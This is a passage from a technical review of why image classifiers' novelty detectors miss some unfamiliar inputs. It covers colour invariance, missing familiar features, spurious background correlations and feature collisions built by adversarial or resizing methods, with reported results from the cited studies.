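An $I_k$ of 0.5 means the component does not respond to the difference in colour, and 1 means it separates the two groups completely. Components with more variance in the training data tended to have a higher $I_k$ (rank correlation 0.47). The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to high-variance components, so even a large change in colour adds little to the score.

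This finding is compatible with the single-domain account, although the two seem opposed. In that account, training shrinks the signs of a foreign domain into directions with very little variance, and the Mahalanobis distance is the score that recovers them best. Both findings can hold because detection depends on the size of a shift relative to the spread of familiar inputs in the same direction.

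Suppose the features of familiar images have a standard deviation of 3 along a colour direction and 0.1 along another direction. An ink mark that moves an image 3 from the mean along the colour direction adds 1 to its squared Mahalanobis distance, which is the average for familiar images in that direction. An image from another domain lies only 0.3 from the mean, but along the narrow direction, which adds 9. With a threshold of 5.99 on the squared distance, which accepts 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis score flags the image from another domain and accepts the inked one. Euclidean distance accepts both, because its threshold for accepting 95% of familiar images is about 5.9.

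This fits the results for both kinds of novelty. On Domain Bench, the Mahalanobis score did much better than the nearest-neighbour distance for other domains. On ink, both scores did much worse for dissimilar colours. The nearest-neighbour distance does not divide by the variance, but features shifted along a direction in which familiar features already vary widely can still end up near some of them.

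The features register the colour of the ink, so the ink is not strictly a case of learned invariance. Lesions vary in colour and colour helps to diagnose them, so it is useful for the network to represent it. However, the score does not separate the ink's colour from ordinary variation.

Discounting colour explains only part of the effect. If the score did nothing else, red and black ink would be about equally easy to detect, because they are otherwise similar. Something must also make red ink stand out more or black ink stand out less. $I_k$ compares one colour of ink with another and does not measure how far either is from familiar images.

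### Two attempted repairs

Colour jitter randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. Anthony and colleagues tried a light and a heavy version. With the Mahalanobis score, light jitter raised the AUROC to 0.856 for red ink and 0.709 for other ink, and heavy jitter raised it to 0.873 and 0.752. The gap between the two groups hardly changed. With the highest class probability as the score, light jitter reversed the gap, lowering the AUROC for red ink to 0.635 and raising it for other ink to 0.718. Heavy jitter lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 points.

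The Mahalanobis result is surprising because colour jitter trains the network to ignore colour, which might be expected to make the ink harder to detect. Jitter may make familiar features vary less along colour directions, so a strong colour stands out more. Jitter also changes colour much less than a thick pen line does, and a network that ignores small colour changes may not ignore large ones.

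The other repair removes the directions that respond most to colour. If the columns of $U$ are the components with the highest $I_k$, the detector replaces the features $F$ with

$$F_\perp = (I - UU^\top)F$$

Anthony and colleagues call the span of these components a nuisance subspace. They found it using the colour charts and then applied it to the ink photographs. The table shows how the Mahalanobis AUROC varied with the number of directions removed.

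| Directions removed | Red ink | Other ink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.770 | 0.636 |
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.670 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.758 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.594 |
| 20 | 0.482 | 0.470 |

Removing five directions nearly closed the gap without retraining, so the remaining features contained enough information to detect the dissimilar ink. This result also suggests that the high-variance explanation is incomplete, since removing directions that the score merely discounted should have had little effect. Along these directions, either familiar images varied so irregularly that they added noise to the score, or the dissimilar ink moved images towards the middle of the familiar range.

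The repair is fragile, as the results for ten and twenty directions show. It also lowered the AUROC of one feature-based method, XOOD-M, from 0.808 to 0.685 for red ink and from 0.639 to 0.610 for other ink. It requires labelled examples of artefacts in both groups of colours. The transfer from charts to ink is encouraging, but both are coloured objects on skin, so the same subspace may not help with an artefact that is unusual in shape or texture.

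### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, consider detectors that treat an input as novel when its largest class score is low. They propose that these detectors respond mainly to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Each class score is a weighted sum of features, many of which are positive when a particular pattern is in the image and zero otherwise. A new object contains fewer of the patterns that belong to known classes, so fewer terms contribute and the largest score falls.

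In a network trained on six classes of CIFAR-10, images of known classes had about ten features with a value above 1, and images of the other four classes had about six. To find out which features responded to the object itself, Dietterich and Guyer took photographs with known objects, blurred the object and left the background sharp. Features whose values fell were responding to the presence of the object. (The outline stayed sharp, so the test could miss features that respond only to that.)

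They then measured how far each feature's contribution to the class score fell below its usual value when the object was new. In the image the detector rated most novel, the contributions fell by 7.5 in total. Features that respond to a known object and raise the score for its class accounted for 6.2 of this. Across 857 images of new objects, the same kind of feature accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

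Under the hypothesis, missing features signal novelty, so hiding a known object should cause false alarms. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling them from new ones fell from 0.671 to 0.540. Learning more specific features should also improve detection. In a test with ten known classes of CIFAR-100, training on 80 additional classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score still used only the original ten classes.

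They also predicted that the largest class score would beat the Mahalanobis distance, because it uses only the features relevant to each class. It did in all five of their tests with new classes. The table compares their CIFAR-10 result with the results for other kinds of novelty. The studies use different output scores, but all depend only on the class scores.

| Novel content | Output score | AUROC, output score | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
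|---|---|---|---|
| New classes, CIFAR-10 | Largest class score | 0.883 | 0.597 |
| New classes, Domain Bench | Energy | 0.780 | 0.784 |
| Other domains, Domain Bench | Energy | 0.876 | 0.944 |
| Red ink | Highest class probability | 0.698 | 0.770 |
| Other ink | Highest class probability | 0.687 | 0.636 |
| Similar colour charts | Highest class probability | 0.575 | 0.967 |
| Dissimilar colour charts | Highest class probability | 0.554 | 0.954 |

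The results on colour charts support the hypothesis as an explanation of class scores. Dietterich and Guyer warned that a new object beside a familiar one would go undetected, because the familiar object still activates all the usual features. A colour chart beside a lesion is an example, and the highest class probability was barely better than chance at detecting the chart.

The same charts count against extending the hypothesis to everything a network learns. Dietterich and Guyer write that detecting missing familiarity appears to be an inherent consequence of learning from data without the novel classes. Yet the Mahalanobis score detected nearly all the charts from the hidden features of networks trained without any charts. The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. Dietterich and Guyer used the last layer of features, while Anthony and colleagues used whichever hidden layer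 worked best. Earlier layers tend to respond to general patterns such as edges and colours.

The effect of colour is harder to explain by missing features. Ink was easier to detect when it resembled the known target, yet a red mark looks somewhat like a lesion, so it should supply familiar features and make the image look more ordinary. Similarity does have that effect with new classes. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, uses "familiarity trap" for the tendency of networks to confuse new classes with similar known ones at high confidence.

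A plausible explanation is that a network can respond to an addition only through the features it has. Features that respond to reddish patches also respond to red ink, and a lesion with a red line may push them to values that no lesion produces alone. Black ink may activate fewer of these features. The chest X-rays fit this explanation, since networks trained on bright hearts were better at detecting bright squares, and those trained on dark hearts were better at detecting dark ones. If the explanation is right, detectors can respond to an unusual amount or combination of familiar features as well as to their absence. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by tracing which features red and black ink activate.

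For images with several objects, Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately, so that a familiar object can't mask a new one. The object finder may itself have learned to ignore whatever did not matter in its training, so they also propose training a general detector of interesting image content. If the detector picks out a region that activates few of the classifier's features, that would be a sign of something new.

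## Novel objects in familiar settings

In the examples so far, training removed attributes that did not help with the task. Training can also make the features depend on the background and neglect the object itself. If most photographs of waterbirds show water, a classifier can label many of them correctly by recognising water. If its features represent the water but not the bird, a boat on a lake will have features similar to those of the familiar waterbirds. Researchers call the link between waterbirds and water a spurious correlation, because it holds in the training data but isn't what makes a bird a waterbird.

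### Objects and environments

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe an input as

$$x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}},\, z_e)$$

The invariant features $z_{\text{inv}}$ are the cues essential to the label, such as the shape of the beak and claws. The environmental features $z_e$, such as a water background, may correlate with the label in training but are not essential to it. The function $\tau$ turns both into pixels. A spurious OOD input, such as the boat on the lake, combines the invariant features of an unknown class with a familiar environment. In a non-spurious OOD input, such as a cat indoors, both the invariant features and the environment are new.

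The Waterbirds dataset consists of images of birds pasted onto scenes of water or land. Its correlation $r$ is the share of each class that appears on its usual background. At $r = 0.5$, the background gives no information about the class. At $r = 0.9$, with equally common classes, it gives 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to determine the label. The other 0.47 bits have to come from the bird, so training still rewards attention to the bird, but less than at $r = 0.5$.

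### Detection as the correlation grows

Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on Waterbirds at three correlation levels, with four runs at each. The spurious test images were scenes of land and water, and the non-spurious ones were house numbers and two other collections of scenes. They also trained on ColorMNIST, which shows the digits 0 and 1 on coloured backgrounds, and tested on other digits on the same backgrounds. For ColorMNIST, $r$ is the probability of each of a digit's two usual colours, so 0.25 means no correlation and 0.45 means that 90% of zeros appear on one of their two colours. The table gives the share of novel images that the energy score accepted at the 95% setting.

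| Training data | Correlation | Spurious | Non-spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.25 | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| ColorMNIST | 0.35 | 13.5% | 0.4% |
| ColorMNIST | 0.45 | 30.5% | 7.7% |
| Waterbirds | 0.5 | 59.89% | 19.2% |
| Waterbirds | 0.7 | 74.22% | 37.4% |
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 74.39% | 51.3% |

The effect of correlation on spurious inputs is clearest for ColorMNIST. On Waterbirds, the rise from 59.89% to 74.39% is about as large as the standard deviation between runs, which was over 12 points for both figures. Detection of non-spurious inputs worsened more, by 32 points. Even without any correlation, the detector accepted three times as many spurious images as non-spurious ones, so a shared background seems to cause much of the difficulty by itself, although house numbers may also be easier to detect for other reasons.

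The networks labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds, so the background largely determines the label when there is no bird. This does not show that the features ignore a bird when there is one, because the networks were right on 96.6% of familiar images, while a classifier that used only the background would be right on 70% at $r = 0.7$.

Ming and colleagues also trained networks to tell grey hair from other hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which about 83% of the people with grey hair were men. The spurious inputs were bald men, and the networks labelled 86.5% of them as grey-haired. This is weaker evidence than the result for scenes, because without a matching group of bald women we can't tell whether the networks 'relied on gender or the bare scalp. Whether bald men are novel here is also debatable, since "not grey" is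 arguably a correct label for them.

The next table compares four scores, with $r$ at 0.45 for ColorMNIST, 0.7 for Waterbirds and about 0.8 for CelebA. The Gram score uses correlations between features within a layer. Each cell gives the share of spurious images accepted, then the share of non-spurious images accepted.

| Score | ColorMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 43.0% / 3.2% | 74.7% / 47.5% | 83.7% / 22.6% |
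| Energy | 30.5% / 7.7% | 74.2% / 37.4% | 71.3% / 13.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 15.0% / 0.04% | 69.35% / 0.80% | 78.8% / 2.3% |
| Gram | 4.3% / 0.05% | 58.3% / 0.7% | 81.2% / 3.1% |

On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis score detected almost every non-spurious image and missed most of the spurious ones, so the features clearly reflected an unfamiliar setting. But this version of the score combines features from all layers, which requires some novel examples for tuning, as Lily Zhang and Ranganath (2023) point out in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*. When they used only the last layer's features, the Mahalanobis score again did worse on spurious inputs. Its performance was poor but fairly stable as the correlation grew, while detection using the highest class probability got worse.

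They explain the two failures differently. The class probabilities follow the background when it predicts the label, so a new object on a known background gets a confident prediction. In their account, the features contain the background at every level of correlation between background and label, so such an input resembles familiar ones in many directions and differs in only a few. A distance that adds up all directions can miss that difference, as in the earlier example with 512 features.

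### A theorem about confidence

Ming and colleagues also prove that some spurious inputs receive arbitrarily confident predictions. Their model has two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and $\eta$ is the probability that $y = 1$. The invariant features are normally distributed with mean $y\mu_{\text{inv}}$ and variance $\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$, and the environmental features with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ differ between environments.

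1. If there are no more environments than environmental features, and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some unit vector $p$ satisfies $p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2 = \beta$ with the same positive $\beta$ in every environment.
2. The best classifier based on $z_{\text{inv}}$ and $p^\top z_e$ then gives $p^\top z_e$ the weight $2\beta$ everywhere. A training method that looks for rules valid in all environments has no reason to reject this shortcut.
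3. Let a new object have invariant features at right angles to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$. They add nothing to the class score, so the background decides:

$$P(y=1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-2\beta\, p^\top z_e - \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)}$$

4. For any confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, a background with $p^\top z_e = \frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c(1-\eta)}{\eta(1-c)}$ produces exactly that confidence.

The proof is sound, but "arbitrarily high" confidence can require unusual backgrounds. Suppose the classes are equally common and the average background of class 1 lies one standard deviation from zero along $p$. A new object on that background gets 88% confidence. To get 99.99%, the background must lie another 3.6 standard deviations out. Only about one in 6,000 class 1 backgrounds is that far out, and a density score would flag it as unusual. If the average background lies two standard deviations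 from zero, a new object on it gets 99.97% confidence, even though the background is typical.

High confidence still does not imply high density, because the theorem's features include $z_{\text{inv}}$. With a single invariant feature, "at right angles" means zero. If the class means lie three standard deviations from zero, the new object's squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class is 9 on an average background. With two features, a threshold of about 6 accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so the Mahalanobis score flags the object even though the classifier labels it with 99.97% confidence. If the class means were only one standard deviation from zero, the squared distance would be 1 and the object would be accepted.

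A conclusion about density therefore also requires that either the features omit what is new about the object or the score gives it too little weight. If the only feature is $p^\top z_e$, and novel inputs have the same mix of backgrounds as familiar ones, then $D = 0$ and no score can detect them. Ming and colleagues cite a result that a classifier using only the background can have a lower loss than one using only the object, when the background separates the classes better. In this model, though, a classifier that uses both does better than either, so the result is no reason to expect training to discard the object.

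### Features from broader training

Testing a network that wasn't trained on the task is one way to check whether that training causes the problem. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP on the spurious Waterbirds images. The Mahalanobis distance on CLIP's image features accepted 2.21% of them. Their own method, MCM, which compares an image with a sentence naming each class and needs no training images, accepted 5.87%. A classifier fine-tuned from CLIP on Waterbirds accepted 39.57% when they scored images by the highest class probability.

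Ming, Cai and colleagues attribute the last result to the spurious correlation in the training set. If they trained only a linear layer on frozen features, as they did for ImageNet, then the features were the same as for the Mahalanobis score, and the loss arose entirely in the output layer. Using CLIP does not guarantee protection against spurious correlations either. *SpurLens* (2025) tested language models that accept images by asking them whether a picture showed a waterbird, and all of them still performed significantly better on some backgrounds than on others.

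In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of features and training more directly. With a frozen ResNet-50 and a correlation of 0.9, the nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 0.986 on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for scores based on features. This is good evidence that the original features distinguished novel inputs from familiar ones and that training on the task weakened that distinction.

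Their detector, SPROD, also corrects for the correlation in the stored examples. It computes the mean feature vector of each class and uses these means to classify the training images. The misclassified images are likely to be exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, so SPROD gives them separate means. It then reassigns each training image to the nearest mean of its class and recomputes the means. A new image's score is its distance to the nearest mean. SPROD's AUROC averaged 0.850 over five benchmarks, compared with 0.803 for the nearest-neighbour distance.

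Near-perfect results on Waterbirds probably overstate how well these methods detect new objects. The familiar images contain a pasted bird, while the novel ones are ordinary photographs of scenery, so a method can tell them apart by whether a bird is present or whether anything has been pasted. Results also depend on how researchers build the test. Zohrabi and colleagues list three published results for MCM with the same CLIP network, in which the share of novel images accepted ranges from 5.87% to 25.66%.

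They also built a more realistic benchmark, Animals MetaCoCo, from photographs of 26 kinds of animal in eight types of setting, such as grass, snow and water. They held out two animals at a time as novel. Here the AUROC was 0.821 for SPROD, 0.797 for both the nearest-neighbour distance and the highest class probability, and 0.629 for the Mahalanobis score. These scores are similar to those for new classes in general, and the advantage of feature distances over class probabilities mostly disappears.

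### Training on images without the object

Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, teaches the network that a background alone is not enough. The method, ASCOOD, measures how strongly each pixel affects the score of the correct class and keeps the gradient $G_{\text{inv}}$ only for the most influential pixels. It then creates an artificial outlier,

$$x' = x + \alpha\, G_{\text{inv}}$$

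with $\alpha$ large enough to destroy the object while leaving most of the background intact. Training rewards correct labels on the original images and equal probabilities for all classes on the outliers. The table compares AUROCs on spurious inputs with those of Zohrabi and colleagues.

| Network | Score | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen (Zohrabi and colleagues) | Highest class probability | 0.623 | 0.460 |
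| Frozen (Zohrabi and colleagues) | Mahalanobis | 0.902 | 0.578 |
| Frozen (Zohrabi and colleagues) | SPROD | 0.988 | 0.616 |
| Trained on the task (Regmi) | Highest class probability | 0.772 | 0.825 |
| Trained on the task (Regmi) | Mahalanobis | 0.738 | 0.594 |
| Trained with outliers (Regmi) | ASCOOD | 0.975 | 0.865 |

ASCOOD improved detection greatly on Waterbirds and slightly on CelebA, with almost no loss of accuracy. Regmi reports that, with the threshold set to catch 95% of the spurious images, ASCOOD also flags 11.37% of the familiar images on Waterbirds and 42.62% on CelebA.

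The method depends on the network to locate the object. If the network relied entirely on water, the most influential pixels would be water, and the outlier would show an intact bird on an altered background. Regmi's examples show altered birds, which fits the evidence from accuracy that these networks use the bird. The outliers also resemble the Waterbirds test images, since both show scenery without a recognisable bird. A boat in the same scene would be a harder test.

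Training on the task has opposite effects on the two collections. On Waterbirds, frozen features with a suitable distance work best. On CelebA, none of the twelve scores that Zohrabi and colleagues tried on frozen features exceeded 0.616, while even scoring by the highest class probability reached 0.825 after training on the task. The studies may define the hair classes differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, ImageNet training requires a network to recognise birds but not hairstyles, so training on hair colour probably adds features that respond to missing hair.

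### Breaking the correlation

Ming and colleagues tried to reduce the reliance on the background that this correlation may cause, using five training methods meant to produce classifiers that work across environments. On Waterbirds at $r = 0.7$, the share of spurious images accepted fell from 74.2% to between 70.8% and 73.8%, a change well within the variation between runs.

Zhang and Ranganath argue that the set-up prevented these methods from working. Each environment was a single background, so performing well on water did not constrain what the network did on land. They instead weight each training image by $p(y)/p(y \mid b)$, where $b$ is the background. With equally common classes and $r = 0.9$, a waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. All four combinations of bird and background then count equally. On Waterbirds at $r = 0.7$, this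 weighting raised the AUROC of the energy score from 0.821 to 0.869.

For scores based on features, they add a penalty on the information that the features and label together carry about the background:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} + \lambda\, I(b;\, f(x), y)$$

Penalising $I(b; f(x))$ alone would still allow a feature that is 1 for birds on their usual background and 0 for the others. This feature is independent of the background in the weighted data, but reveals it completely once the label is known. The full penalty generally improved the Mahalanobis score on spurious inputs, though not on ColorMNIST. The results for CelebA at $r = 0.9$ varied too much to be conclusive. An engineer must know beforehand which attribute to remove. For centred objects, the outer border of the image worked about as well as a background label.

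This penalty deliberately makes the features ignore the background, so it replaces one ignored attribute with another. In the available tests, detection of non-spurious inputs generally stayed the same or improved. But those inputs contain a new object as well as a new setting, so a detector can catch them without responding to the setting. Detection would get worse for a known bird in an unfamiliar setting. Zhang and Ranganath would accept this, since factory inspectors want to find defective products, not working products in new surroundings. But in a system where a changed background means that someone has connected the wrong camera, ignoring the background could hide the fault.

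The penalty applies only to backgrounds in the training data, so a very different one may still change the features. More recent methods for classification use a wider range of backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) learns to separate foreground from background using 287 hand-labelled masks. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses an image generator to repaint the background of every training image four times, sometimes with settings absent from the original data. If the network learns to ignore all of these backgrounds, its features will depend more on the object, and fewer unfamiliar settings will stand out.

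## Inputs constructed to share the features of familiar ones

In the experiments so far, the novel inputs came from existing collections of images, and some happened to resemble familiar inputs in a network's features. Researchers have also deliberately constructed or searched for such inputs. Their results show how different two inputs can look while having the same or nearly the same features, which is called a feature collision. The results don't measure how often a detector will fail in ordinary use.

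### Inputs that a network treats alike

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, describe a network's invariances through the sets of inputs that it treats like a given input $x$:

$$\{x^* : f(x^*) = f(x)\} \subseteq \{x^* : \ell(x^*) = \ell(x)\} \subseteq \{x^* : c(x^*) = c(x)\}$$

Here $f$ gives the features at some layer, $\ell$ the class scores (logits) and $c$ the predicted class. Each set contains the one before it, because the features determine the logits and the logits determine the class. Inputs with equal features get the same density score, and inputs with equal logits, usually a much larger set, get the same energy score. Inputs that share only a predicted class may have very different features, so a density score may still detect an image that fools the classifier.

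When an input is altered, a network is too sensitive if its output changes but the correct label doesn't, and too invariant if the correct label changes but its output doesn't. Both can apply to one image. Suppose someone slightly alters a photograph of a cat, and the network then gives it the same output as a photograph of a dog. The network is too sensitive because the slight alteration changed its output, and too invariant because it gives the altered cat and the dog the same output.

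Training can also make a network ignore information that is relevant to the task, if that information is redundant. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with points on two spheres. In their main experiment, the points have 100 coordinates and the spheres have radii of 1 and 10. A classifier could ignore the last coordinate, compute a point's length from the other 99 and compare it with 5.5. It would misclassify a point on the outer sphere only if the ignored coordinate held about 70% or more of the squared length. That coordinate holds 1% on average, and the chance that it holds 70% or more is below one in $10^{25}$, so no realistic test set would expose the flaw. Yet changing that coordinate alone can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without affecting the classifier's output.

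### Metameric sampling

To find such invariances in trained networks, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network $F$, which has as many outputs as inputs and never maps two inputs to the same output. For $C$ classes, the first $C$ outputs, $z_s$, serve as logits. The classifier ignores the rest, $z_n$. Metameric sampling combines the logits of image A with the unused variables of image B and runs the network backwards:

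$$x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s^A,\, z_n^B)$$

The new image has exactly the same logits as A. Its appearance depends on how the network divides the visible content between $z_s$ and $z_n$.

The network classified every test point on the two spheres correctly, but any point on the inner sphere could be moved to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on the variables that the network did not use for its prediction ($z_n$), did not make this error, so those variables still held the missing information. With handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs from ImageNet, the constructed images looked like B, the image that supplied $z_n$. An ImageNet picture could therefore show a different object while all 1,000 of its class probabilities stayed the same.

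The ImageNet network's most likely class was wrong for 29.5% of test images, compared with 30.43% for ResNet-18 and 24.70% for ResNet-50, so it was a reasonably good classifier for its time. Invertibility did not cause the problem either, since Jacobsen and colleagues also found it in an ordinary ResNet. They adjusted images until their logits approximately matched those of another image, and the content could still differ completely.

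The collision exists only for a score computed from the logits alone. Because $F$ is invertible, the full vector $(z_s, z_n)$ of the new image differs from that of A, and a score that uses both parts can distinguish the two images. The combination may even be conspicuous. Suppose $z_s$ and $z_n$ are single numbers with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95 in familiar images. A constructed image with $z_s = 1$ and $z_n = -1$ has ordinary values of both, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 40, far above the threshold of 5.99 that accepts 95% of familiar images. If the two parts were independent, the squared distance would be only 2, and the image would be accepted.

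### Independence cross-entropy

Ordinary cross-entropy rewards a network for putting information about the label into $z_s$, but does not penalise it for leaving a copy in $z_n$. The remedy that Jacobsen and colleagues propose, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier $q$ that tries to read the label from $z_n$:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid z_s) + \log q_\phi(y \mid z_n)\big]$$

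The network learns to classify correctly from $z_s$ while making $q$ fail. A further term encourages $z_s$ and $z_n$ to be independent.

On MNIST, the new loss left the error from the logits almost unchanged, at 0.38% compared with 0.39%, but raised the error of a classifier trained on $z_n$ from 0.34% to 27.70%. When Jacobsen and colleagues kept $z_s$ fixed and varied $z_n$, only the digit's style changed. They conclude that they removed most of the label information from $z_n$, but guessing would give an error of about 90%. By Fano's inequality, an error of 27.70% means that $z_n$ still carries at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits that identify a digit.

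They also prove a guarantee for the ideal case in which $z_n$ carries no information about the label. If the distribution of inputs changes without making $z_n$ informative about the label, alone or in combination with $z_s$, the logits contain all the label information in the changed inputs. As printed, the theorem equates this amount with the label information in the original inputs, but the proof does not establish that equality. Replacing every image with noise would satisfy the assumptions and leave the logits with no information about the label.

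In one test, each training digit had an extra pixel whose position revealed its class, and the test digits had no such pixel. An invertible network trained with ordinary cross-entropy mislabelled 57.09% of the test digits, compared with 34.73% for the same architecture trained with the new loss. The loss helps against spurious correlations because it discourages the network from using the extra pixel and leaving the shape of the digit in $z_n$.

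It doesn't solve the problem of novelty, because it only moves information about the known labels. An attribute like $x_2$ in the two-attribute example carries no information about those labels, so $q$ can't use it and training doesn't push the network to move it into $z_s$. A score computed only from the logits would still treat (2, 50) as familiar. The invertible network does preserve $x_2$, but a detector has to use $z_n$ to find it.

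### Feature adversaries

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, constructed images that match another image's hidden features instead of its logits. Given a source image $x_s$ and a guide image $x_g$, a feature adversary is a solution to

$$\min_x\; \lVert f(x) - f(x_g)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_s\rVert_\infty < \delta$$

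The constraint lets each colour value change by at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 10$ on a scale of 255, the altered image looks almost exactly like the source. In CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, the average distance between the altered image's features and the guide's at a late layer was 12% of the original distance between source and guide. In a test with 100 pairs, the network gave the altered image the guide's class in 95 cases and the source's class in none.

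Closeness to a familiar image limits what a nearest-neighbour score can detect. By the triangle inequality, the distance to the k-th nearest training vector can differ between two inputs by no more than the distance between their own feature vectors:

$$|r_k(x) - r_k(x_g)| \le \lVert \bar z - \bar z_g\rVert$$

If the guide image has a score of 0.30 and the altered image's features are 0.05 away, the altered image must score between 0.25 and 0.35. A detector with a threshold of 0.40 would accept both. The same argument applies when the source image shows an unknown object. However, Sabour and colleagues used ImageNet photographs and a few others, and did not test novelty detectors.

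The Mahalanobis distance has no such general limit, since even a small deviation can add a lot to it in a direction of low variance. Sabour and colleagues fitted a Gaussian around each guide image and found that the altered images had likelihoods typical of the guide's neighbours. However, their Gaussian uses the same variance for every direction outside its main ones, so it could miss a deviation in a direction where the variance is especially low. Attacks aimed at the Mahalanobis score itself are better evidence that it is vulnerable too.

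Feature adversaries are weak evidence of what *training* makes a network ignore. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, the method still reduced the average feature distance to between 12% and 26% of the original, depending on how they drew the weights. They suggest that the network's structure may be partly responsible. The effect also depends on the features being very sensitive, since a barely visible change to the source moves them a long way. The method often failed with hand-drawn digits and with a network fine-tuned on a narrower set of images.

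### Checking several layers

A detector can make collisions harder by comparing features at several layers. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) finds the training examples nearest to an input at each layer and gives a prediction low credibility if their labels disagree with it. Its developers tested it with feature adversaries that matched another class at the first layer. These changed the predicted class for 19.6% of MNIST digits and 70.0% of SVHN house numbers. The limits on the change to the input were 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for SVHN on a scale from 0 to 1, both well above the 0.04 that Sabour and colleagues used.

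The developers replied that many of the successful images had become ambiguous or now showed the digit that DkNN predicted. If an altered 3 has become a 5, calling it a 5 is correct. They gave examples but did not ask people to label all the images, so the true error rate is unknown. Their explanation is plausible, because the first layer preserves much of the picture and is hard to match without changing what the picture shows. Sabour and colleagues also found early layers harder to match. At the second convolutional layer of CaffeNet, the distance fell only to about 66% of the original. The DkNN test measured changes of class, not how often DkNN would give a novel object high credibility.

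### Collisions in newer image models

In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) found similar collisions in CLIP and in ImageBind, a related model. On every image they tried, a change too small to notice could bring its features close to those of a very different image. They explain the geometry with a linear approximation:

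$$f(x + \Delta x) \approx f(x) + J\,\Delta x$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. With more pixels than features, some changes satisfy $J\,\Delta x = 0$ and have almost no effect. Other directions have a strong effect, so a small step can move the features far. Small changes that imitate another image must use the sensitive directions, because a step with $J\,\Delta x = 0$ leaves the features where they were.

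In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) found different, unaltered images with nearly identical CLIP features. They searched two large collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's features but below 0.6 in DINOv2's. They used 150 of these "CLIP-blind" pairs to build a test of 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if they answered both of its questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. Most of the image-reading language models of the time scored below that.

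The differences fell into nine groups, including orientation, number and viewpoint. Larger CLIP-type models with more training data improved clearly on only two groups, colour and the state of an object. Each group had only 15 pairs, so small differences between models mean little, but even the best model matched only 39.3% of all the pairs to their descriptions. These failures fit the account of learned invariance better than feature adversaries do, because few of the captions CLIP learns from mention, for example, which way a dog is facing. A detector that uses CLIP's features could therefore do well on new kinds of object and still miss a component mounted backwards.

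The search can't find differences that DINOv2 also ignores. The collisions are only approximate. For vectors of length one, a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of 0.32, which a suitable score might detect.

### Exact collisions before the network

No score computed from a network's features can separate two inputs whose features are exactly equal, but if the features differ at all, some score can separate that pair. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Certified Interface Aliases* for models that answer questions about images. If a model must judge one image of a pair as correct and the other as incorrect, its best possible accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D)$, where $D$ is the total variation distance between what it receives from the two images. When the processing involves no randomness, $D$ is 0 if the two results are identical and 1 if they differ at all. When the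 features are nearly equal, scores that change gradually, such as the nearest-neighbour distance, can differ only slightly between the two inputs.

Cakiroglu and colleagues made different images exactly equal by exploiting the software that shrinks an image before the network receives it. If the software averages neighbouring pixels in pairs, for example, pixels of 140 and 60 give the same result as two pixels of 100. Real resizing uses more complicated weighted averages, but the weights are integers, and some patterns of integer changes to the pixels cancel exactly. They used such patterns to draw small marks that vanish when the image shrinks. One image might show three marks and another two, so the correct count differs even though the network receives the same input.

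All 45 pairs constructed for three models produced identical results after resizing, while none of 147 control pairs did. The construction was possible in 17 of the 20 resizing configurations examined and provably impossible in the other three. Natural images rarely have a suitable size, and the method doesn't work on systems that process images at their original resolution. Even among 200 benchmark images resized to a suitable size, only 48 yielded identical pairs, and the marks were clearly legible in just eight.

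The information is lost before the image reaches any trained component, so better training could not recover it. A density model fitted to the pixels the network receives would also miss the difference. A system would have to examine the original image to detect it.

### Training detectors against small changes

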